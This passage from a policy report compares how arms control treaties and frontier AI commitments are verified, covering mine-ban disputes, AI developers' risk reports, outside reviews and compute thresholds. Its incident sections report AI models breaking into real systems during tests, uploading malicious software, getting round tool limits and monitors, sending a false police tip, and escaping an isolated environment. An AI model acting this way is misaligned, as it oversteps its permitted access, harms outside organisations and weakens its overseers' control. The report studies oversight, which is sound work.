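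Other countries usually learned of these attacks within hours, so more inspection of declared depots would not have made the response more credible. But it might have reduced the means available for an attack if inspectors had found more of the undeclared material. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, about four times as many as Syria had declared. Since 2013, other treaty members had had the right to request a challenge inspection at any of these sites.

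### Anti-personnel mines

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention goes much further than Amended Protocol II. Its members must immediately stop using, producing, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines, destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined areas within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a report by campaigners against mines and cluster munitions. The treaty has no routine inspections, but Article 8 contains a fact-finding procedure.

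A member first sends questions through the UN Secretary-General. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the member can take the matter to a meeting of the members, which can vote by majority to send up to nine experts. The experts can arrive on 72 hours' notice and stay for at most two weeks. The American annex of 2001 had the same time limits.

For more than 25 years no member used the procedure. Members preferred informal talks, which sometimes worked. In 2013 Yemen acknowledged that its forces had laid mines near the capital two years earlier, though no mission had gone there. This supports Chayes and Chayes' preference for dialogue, but the admission came from a new government and concerned units that had been loyal to the old one.

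#### Thailand's request

On 24 July 2025, the day fighting broke out on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs instructed its ambassador at the UN to request clarification under Article 8. It accused Cambodia of laying new mines on Thai territory. Mine Action Review, which assesses mine clearance around the world, reports that 13 Thai soldiers were injured between July 2025 and February 2026.

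Thailand (2025) told the members at their December meeting that nobody had used Article 8 before and that Thailand had shown the "utmost restraint". By then, Cambodia had replied through the Secretary-General, and Thailand had responded with more information. In its speech to the meeting, which Thailand's Public Relations Department published as *Evidence Confirms Landmines along Thai-Cambodian Border Were Newly Planted by Cambodia*, Thailand called for an independent fact-finding mission, which it said would take politics out of the dispute.

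Cambodia continued to deny the accusation. In February 2026 its mine authority said the country had laid no new mines and the border still contained old ones from decades of conflict, the state news agency AKP reported in *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border* (2026). The border is among the most heavily mined in the world, so the explanation is plausible in general. Experts could test it for a particular mine by examining the mine's condition, its markings and the soil around it.

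Thailand could let experts examine the mines on its own side of the border without using Article 8. Its delegate said in *Right of Reply 2* that the government had already helped a team of observers from Southeast Asian countries and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines visit the sites. They could examine the mines but had no access to Cambodia's depots, orders or soldiers. A mission under Article 8 could have sought that evidence in Cambodia.

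A majority of members could have authorised such a mission without Cambodia's consent. Thailand instead asked the Secretary-General to use his good offices and urged Cambodia to agree. It may have expected to lose a vote, or thought a mission without Cambodian help would achieve little. Other members also had little to gain from choosing sides between two governments that had just been fighting.

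The members have a permanent compliance committee, but it relies on cooperation. Cambodia was on the committee in June 2025, a month before Thailand's accusation, according to the Mine Ban Convention's *Committee on Cooperative Compliance* (2025). In November 2026, 16 months after the request, the annual Landmine Monitor still attributed the new mines on the border to "unconfirmed actors", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

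#### Ukraine and the five withdrawals

Although Ukraine's case was easier to establish, it was harder to act on. The Mine Ban Convention's Committee on Cooperative Compliance met Ukrainian representatives three times between February and June 2025 to discuss alleged mine use by Ukrainian forces and possible transfers of mines to Ukraine. In July, Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty.

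The treaty does not allow a member to suspend it, or to leave during a war. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other members affirmed this at a December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, and called on Ukraine to stay engaged. The United States, which had never joined the treaty, had already announced in late 2024 that it would supply Ukraine with mines the treaty bans. Mines were slowing Russian attacks, and Ukraine could expect help from its largest military supplier and criticism from the other members, so it had much more to gain from a breach than it could expect to lose.

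Five other members left openly. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The six-month notice periods ended on 27 December, 10 January and 20 February. Abramson describes this as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start producing mines.

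The remaining members expressed regret. New Zealand, speaking for itself and four Latin American countries, complained that the text understated the damage. Some delegations sympathised with the departing countries' security concerns, and nobody proposed a penalty that might have changed their minds. With Lebanon's accession, the treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to ABC News.

*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) shows that all five countries joined between 2003 and 2012 and reconsidered after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When they joined, they expected to lose little by giving up mines, and Finland destroyed more than a million. The invasion made them value mines more, so the promise became much deeper, in Downs and his colleagues' sense, although its text had not changed.

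Inspection could not have kept these states in the treaty. They feared Russia, which had never joined, so its mines were not a breach for inspectors to find. In the inequality for the honest state, *r* was effectively 1, and better detection of cheating by other members would have made no difference. Only Russian membership, a stronger defence without mines or a lower threat of invasion could have changed the calculation much.

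The withdrawals do show one advantage of an exit clause. These governments could have made mines in secret, but instead they announced their plans six months in advance, which gave other states time to object and prepare.

### Using the right to inspect

The table compares how the four conditions applied. The judgments about gain are rough, since no government publishes what it expects from a breach.

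| Ban | Gain from a breach | Visible without inspectors? | Time to respond | Response | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Small | Injuries yes, unlawful design no | Ample | Untested | Small gain |
| Biological weapons | Large in Soviet leaders' view | Hardly, until a defector spoke | Bought by nuclear deterrence | Private pressure | Hidden production |
| Chemical weapons in Syria | Large during the civil war | Attacks yes, hidden stocks no | Too late for the victims | Strong threat in 2013, limited strikes later | Strength of the response |
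| Anti-personnel mines | Small for most members, large near Russia after 2022 | Mines yes, the user often not | Usually ample | Mostly criticism | Change in the gain |

The Soviet biological programme is the clearest case in which inspection might have changed the result, but the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. Inspectors would have contributed little to the ban on blinding lasers. The attacks in Syria continued in full view, and the five states that left the mine ban had not hidden anything.

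Routine, scheduled inspections have an important advantage over inspections on request, because nobody has to make an accusation to start one. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections, and a visit to a chemical plant implies no suspicion of its owner. A challenge inspection requires one government to accuse another, risk being wrong and accept the diplomatic consequences. States have therefore never requested one, although it is the most powerful instrument in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

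Even an inspectorate that can demand inspections on its own authority needs governments to back those demands. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the following month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency had detected a discrepancy early enough for a response, but the response was up to the United States and other governments. They negotiated a freeze of the reactor programme in 1994 and put off the inspection for years.

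## AI commitments that rest on self-reporting

The main international arrangements for frontier AI work much as the Convention does. States or companies make promises and then describe in their own words how they are keeping them. The European Union is the exception, because since August 2026 its officials have been able to examine models and fine the companies that supply them. AI developers have disclosed more about their own failures than governments usually do in compliance reports. Outsiders have checked some of these disclosures, which gives some evidence of their reliability.

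### Seoul, Hiroshima and the Council of Europe

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set the threshold at which the company considered severe risks intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold.

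The companies set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has reached them. They promised to be open about how they apply their frameworks, except where this would increase risks or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep that promise by saying so.

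METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, or 60% of the 20 signatories. States report under Amended Protocol II at a similar rate. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The scores measure only what the companies wrote, so a company with a thin document might still be careful in practice.

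Outsiders could see when companies published late. xAI published only a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its account of the model's safety testing about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments don't assign anyone to decide who was right, so the dispute ended much as state A's complaint against state B would under the 2006 decision. Outsiders also could not see whether a company had applied its thresholds honestly to a model it had not released.

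The G7 group of rich democracies has a more regular system. In 2023 it agreed on the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers, and in February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, opened a reporting framework for it. Organisations answer a seven-section questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their models from theft, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer did. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Its questions are more pointed than those on the Convention's forms, but participation is voluntary and a developer can answer most of the questions by describing its policies.

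The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, so it imposes legal duties. It had ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. Signing does not bind them to carry it out. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

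Each party must report to a conference of the parties on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. Parties must also have independent domestic oversight bodies, which the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does not require. But the reports cover laws and policies, so a government could report fully without mentioning any particular model. The treaty also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, so a developer's most capable unreleased models could fall outside it.

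### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, request access to the source code, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

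The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Main content | Who can check | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies | Their own safety frameworks | Nobody assigned | 12 of 20 had published by 2025 |
| Hiroshima Process | Companies and other organisations | Answers to a questionnaire | Nobody; the OECD publishes them | 20 in the first round |
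| Council of Europe convention | States | Measures to carry out the treaty | National oversight bodies; other parties can question reports | Ten signatories on the first day |
| EU AI Act | Companies | Documentation, risk assessments, serious incidents | European Commission | Compulsory for models on the EU market |

The Commission still depends on companies for much of its information, since it will often use their own documents and incident reports to decide where to look. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is debatable how far the Commission can investigate an accident inside a laboratory. But unlike a government that writes "no change" in a compliance report, a company that writes it to the Commission has to consider that an official may ask for the evidence.

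### What reviewers learned from the private version

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a report on catastrophic risks from its models every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period to 15 July 2026 and has a public version and a fuller private one. The chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, includes Claude's review of the assessment.

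The public version contains admissions that a government would be unlikely to put in a compliance report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed that the filters had been off for eleven months, and gave itself a worse safety verdict than in February. A commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists an instance of unmonitored agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) with access to sensitive resources, and misaligned behaviour that the company had directly trained on during a production run. Developers can evidently report against their own interest. It is harder to judge what they left out, and the private version helps with that.

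Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the private text for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to safeguards and training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

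The withheld material most affected the reviewers' view of monitoring. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not reach all use of its agents, but leaves out the specific weaknesses, partly to keep future models from learning about them. After reading the withheld examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would have reached the same conclusion about overall risk, but would have placed too much confidence in monitoring, one of the safeguards supporting it. That error will matter more as models become more capable, because the reviewers were reassured mainly by the models' limited capability.

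The reviewers relied on Anthropic's document and did not examine the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review. It made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A second comparison concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, though it said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private text. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.5.

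The difference matters because Anthropic uses such measures to decide when to take extra precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A company that judges whether its own models have crossed a threshold can decide a borderline case in its own favor without being dishonest.

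For that work METR had much more access, including extensive unpublished data, but Anthropic kept a majority of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative out of the public version, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. This is Coe and Vaynman's dilemma on a small scale, because the figures that would best show how fast a laboratory is moving could also help its rivals catch up.

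Readers therefore have to trust METR as well as Anthropic, and some do not. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

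The Convention's pool of experts may be a better comparison for METR, since it also acts only by invitation. METR has been more useful than the pool appears to have been, because it publishes its views and has publicly disagreed with a developer that invited it. Its reviews can also lead a developer to change its report. After its earlier review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published both its original and updated assessments. But the arrangement works only with developers that agree to it, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

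Limited access also restricts what evaluators can conclude about a new model. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident view would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

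### Incidents that developers found late

An AI developer's honest report can still be wrong because the developer may not know what its own models have done, whereas a government that lays a minefield knows it has done so, even if it lies about it.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The company found no other case as serious.

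Preparing for an outside investigation thus exposed a gap in the company's own account before the investigation began. This is evidence that people check their records more carefully when somebody else is about to read them, a benefit of inspection that the sampling formula for mines leaves out.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task and acted recklessly. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library used by Python programmers, and 15 systems installed it. In a later test, one of the company's monitoring tools missed this incident because it accepted the model's stated reasoning that everything was simulated.

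Victims were not a reliable source of warning either. Two affected companies did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news article. Unlike survivors of an incendiary attack, a company whose password is stolen may not know it was attacked.

Other incidents came to light sooner or through other people. The table gives the approximate delays.

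| Event | When it happened | Who disclosed it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January 2026 | Anthropic | 9 September |
| Contractors use Claude with bioweapon filters off | Over eleven months | Anthropic | 14 August |
| Claude Mythos 5 exceeds the limits of a British government test | Before August 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |
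| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to police | July 2026 | Anthropic | October |
| OpenAI research model reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | 25 September |

The British case shows what a government can contribute by running its own tests. The institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Because the institute ran the tests itself, the developer could not have kept the incident quiet. The institute published its findings first, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed eleven weeks later.

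The police case came from a wider review. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic called the effects minimal, briefed the White House, notified the agencies and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

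It did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant readers could not ask the victims whether the account was complete. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) and other press coverage reported details of one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

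The detection time *D*, how long it takes others to discover a problem, ranged from days to most of a year in these cases. Those delays were tolerable because the harm was small. The table includes only incidents that somebody found, so it probably understates the typical delay. It is also a poor guide to which developer is safest, since a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents to report than one that searches none.

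### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI detected its September incident much faster. A model working on an information-retrieval task in an isolated environment exploited weak filtering of the system that translates internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. According to 千龙网's summary of OpenAI's account, automated monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, human reviewers received it three minutes later, and the company blocked the route at two layers. OpenAI said it would not resume the training run and would start a new one.

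OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with outside tools. ChatGPT and the paid developer service continued as normal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

Outsiders could confirm little of this. Anybody could see that ChatGPT was still working, but not whether training had stopped. Even the starting date was unclear from the press. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) placed the decision on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed other incidents involving government websites, but according to the dates OpenAI gave later, the pause had by then lasted five days without the public knowing. An eleven-day pause is also too short to show up in the timing of product releases.

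Organisations outside OpenAI held some of the evidence about the government websites. The Department of Education found no sign that its website or databases had been affected, and the Securities and Exchange Commission said that no nonpublic information had been accessed. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The agencies could compare OpenAI's account of the websites with their own records, but to check its account of the pause they would have needed records from inside its data centres.

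OpenAI probably did stop. Many of its employees would have known if it had not, and a false announcement would have been a serious risk for a company already under political pressure. A partial pause would be easier to overstate, since the company decided which models counted as its most capable and which work counted as training. A rival developer deciding whether to slow down in return would have had to trust OpenAI on both decisions. Rules on use and rules on production differ in a similar way, because a model that attacks a website may leave traces with the victim, while one that keeps training in a closed data centre leaves none.

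### Autonomous weapons

The same difficulty affects autonomous weapons, the one AI subject that the Convention's parties are discussing. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, and most arrangements for civilian AI leave them out. The Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

In November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which was much less than many had wanted. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed to begin negotiations. Løvold describes how the text was weakened during the last days, from a "framework protocol" to a protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then to one with binding and non-binding elements, and finally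 to an instrument of no stated kind. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept any negotiations.

Russia was one of several obstacles. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, as Stanciuc reports. The experts are to report back in 2028. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could be viewed less positively.

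None of these disputes was about inspection. The expert group's report of September 2026, which Løvold describes as heavily watered down, came out of several years of drafts that left compliance to each state. The chair's 2025 drafts relied on national legal reviews, testing, training and investigation through a state's own chain of command, and no international body would verify any of these. In 2019 the group had agreed that states were free to choose how to conduct legal reviews, and it encouraged them to exchange good practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

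A legal review is a government's own assessment of whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires one, but does not require the state to disclose it. The United States, which is outside that protocol, conducts reviews under its own rules. A review could do a lot of good if the lawyers see realistic test results and can stop a programme, but other governments usually learn at most that it took place.

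Even if a state let outsiders examine a weapon, they would have trouble checking how it was controlled. Suppose a drone destroys a truck carrying civilians, and investigators recover its camera and processor. An operator may have chosen the truck and guided the drone all the way. The operator may have chosen the truck but let software steer the last 500 metres because of radio jamming. The software may have chosen the truck by itself. The wreckage could look the same in all three cases, and a recording of radio signals would not reliably distinguish the second from the third, since the drone could have been out of radio contact at the end in both. Investigators would need the drone's logs and the operator's orders, which the attacking army holds.

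Some rules under discussion would be even harder to verify because they concern the quality of human judgment. If an operator has two seconds to approve each target and approves every one, the log shows human control, but the operator may have contributed almost nothing to the decisions.

A mine's iron content is much easier to inspect than a drone's software settings because it stays the same between the depot and the field. Suppose inspectors draw 300 drones at random from a stock of 10,000 and find that all of them require human approval before an attack. As with a sample of 300 mines, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the stock lacked that setting on the day of the visit. But the army could change the setting on all 10,000 drones with a software update the next morning.

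## Whether a frontier AI agreement could be credible without verification

A data centre is as hard to judge from outside as a drone's software, because the same chips can train a new model one week and serve customers the next. A critic of an unverified agreement on frontier AI can argue from this in four steps:

- A government or company could gain a great deal by cheating.
- It could hide the training of a model and its use inside the organisation.
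- Others would discover the breach too late.
- Their response would be too weak to deter it.

If all four claims are true, a state that keeps the agreement relies on its rival's word, much as Western governments relied on the Soviet Union's word under the ban on biological weapons. Those governments also had nuclear deterrence to limit the damage from cheating, and frontier AI has no clear equivalent. The evidence for the claims is uneven, and they apply to some rules much more than to others.

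### How much a violator could gain

The gain from joining an agreement depends mainly on whether a lead in AI lasts. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other in advance. If each expects to catch up with the other's advances, both may want the warning, because a surprise followed by a hurried mobilisation would harm them more than secrecy would help them. But if a large enough lead brings lasting superiority, the leading country has no reason to join. Daley assumes that the two countries share an interest in warning and does not try to prove it.

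A lead could also grow by itself, because models help build their successors. If a violator worked in secret for six months with models that doubled its research speed, while its rival stood still, it would gain a year of ordinary progress. The rival could make up that year in six months if it had equally good models, but it would not have them, and the violator would keep working in the meantime.

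On the other hand, a secret model is less useful than an open one. The violator cannot sell access to it, and needs more chips to run thousands of copies. Using it against other countries may reveal that it exists. A very large gain is still plausible, but this claim has the least direct evidence of the four.

### Hiding a training run

To hide a large training run, a state has to hide chips, electricity use and heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be for outsiders not to notice it. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

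A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. An automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

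The more chips a site has, the less time a training run takes. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, the run takes *T* / (*N* × 4 × 10^14) seconds, where *T* is the training compute in operations and *N* is the number of chips. The table gives the results for three sizes of run.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | Visibility if nobody tries to hide it |
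|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | High |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | Satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | Resembles an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years | Almost none |

A violator that needs 10^26 operations to train a dangerous model must either build a site that satellites can probably find or wait for years. If it needs only 10^25, it can finish in less than ten months with 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building. Whether a state can hide its training therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that amount falls as developers find more efficient methods.

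Deliberate concealment makes larger sites possible. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They used data from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest with further work, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

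The simplest place for a state to hide AI training is an ordinary industrial building, because chips can arrive in normal deliveries and staff can come and go without raising suspicion. The sea is probably a worse choice. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a state could in principle train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under water, but large runs need constant hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult there. Underground sites are easier to maintain than underwater ones.

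A hidden project needs more chips than one successful training run requires, because researchers also use compute for experiments and failed attempts. A project with 1,000 chips would therefore probably depend on methods that others had already developed, which it could copy from publications or steal.

### Discovery and response

Discovery and response are timely only if together they take less than *A*, the time until the violator has a decisive advantage. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents finishes a training run of 10^25 operations in 29 days. If an intelligence service finds the site after two months, the model will be complete, and the violator may already have copied it to other sites. Daley notes that discovery at that stage provides information but no warning.

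The violator still has to turn the model into an advantage, for instance through weapons research or cyber operations. That could take months, so discovering the violation after training ends may still be early enough. But nobody has a reliable estimate of this time, *A*, and it would shrink if the model sped up work on its successor.

Other states could respond to a violation by cutting off chip supplies, imposing sanctions, sabotaging the site or resuming their own development. Resuming development is the most credible response, because it serves their own interests and needs no ally's approval. But it does not take away the violator's lead.

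States usually need partners to respond more strongly to a suspected violation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. Under an AI agreement, the suspected violator might well be a great power itself.

### The assumption that decides the result

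As with any unverified ban, a state should join only if the agreement is worth more to it than the expected loss from a rival's cheating, or *B* > *r*(1 − *p*)*L*. For AI, the loss *L* from a breach discovered too late includes only the harm from having held back, because without an agreement the rival would be building the same models openly.

The table is based on illustrative values. The agreement is worth 10, the rival has a 20% chance of cheating, and the chance of discovering cheating in time is 30% without the rival's cooperation and 80% with strong verification.

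| Rival's lead if it cheats | Loss *L* | Expected loss at 30% | Expected loss at 80% | Worth joining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | 7 | 2 | Yes, even without verification |
| Long | 200 | 28 | 8 | Only with verification |
| Decisive | 1,000 | 140 | 40 | No |

The size of the loss matters most because its plausible values differ by a factor of 20, while better verification reduces the expected loss by only a factor of 3.5. If the lead is decisive, the expected loss falls to 10 only when the chance of timely discovery reaches 95%. More suspicion can also change the result. If the chance of cheating is 40%, the expected loss from even a short lead is 14 without verification, and the state should stay out.

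The calculation is too optimistic in one respect because it keeps the chance of cheating fixed. In a race, one side gains much of what the other loses, so a decisive lead also makes cheating more tempting. If the response would impose a loss of 60 on the violator, a 30% chance of timely discovery deters cheating only when the gain is below 18. A violator that keeps its lead after discovery would cheat for a gain of 200 even if it were certain to be caught.

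It may be too pessimistic in another respect. A government might fear that an unrestrained race will produce AI that nobody can control. The agreement might then be worth 200 to it, more than the expected loss of 140 in the worst case, so it should join even without verification. A rival with the same fear also has less to gain from building the model in secret. An unverified agreement is therefore much easier to defend if both governments consider the technology dangerous to whoever builds it than if either considers it mainly a way to win.

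### What outsiders can see of each rule

The potential loss also depends on what the agreement forbids. The table compares five possible rules.

| Rule | Visible without consent | Hidden | Likely loss from undiscovered cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Chip sales, large sites, power use | Operations used for each model | Possibly very large |
| Pause in training | Release dates, sites that shut down completely | Whether active chips are training or serving customers | Grows with the length of the pause |
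| Ban on certain uses | Attacks that leave victims and traces | Domestic and military use, who gave an order | Depends on the use |
| Safety testing | Behaviour of released models | Unreleased models, unfavourable results | Moderate, unless a dangerous model is in secret use |
| Incident reporting | Incidents that affect outsiders, leaks | Incidents inside the developer | Usually small |

#### A cap on training compute

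Outsiders know a fair amount about the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, for example, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. But a cap applies to the operations used to train one model, which are hard to infer from chip supply because developers also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers, and can rent more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

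In December 2026, Anthropic stated that public estimates of the training compute for its Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less.

Anthropic had already corrected one such estimate. After a writer published an article, the company told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to his note reproduced in Willison (2025).

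If outsiders tend to overestimate training compute, they may accuse a developer that is keeping to the cap, and they may also set the cap too high. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the thresholds in four proposed agreements. The strictest would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations, another those above 10^25, and two only those above 10^27. Under the last two, a developer could have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models with a factor of ten to spare, although it would have needed a licence for runs above 10^25.

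Anthropic's training compute figures are self-reported, and an AI company has a commercial reason to appear efficient. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged a competitive downside to releasing them. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended that regulators lower their threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOPs, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

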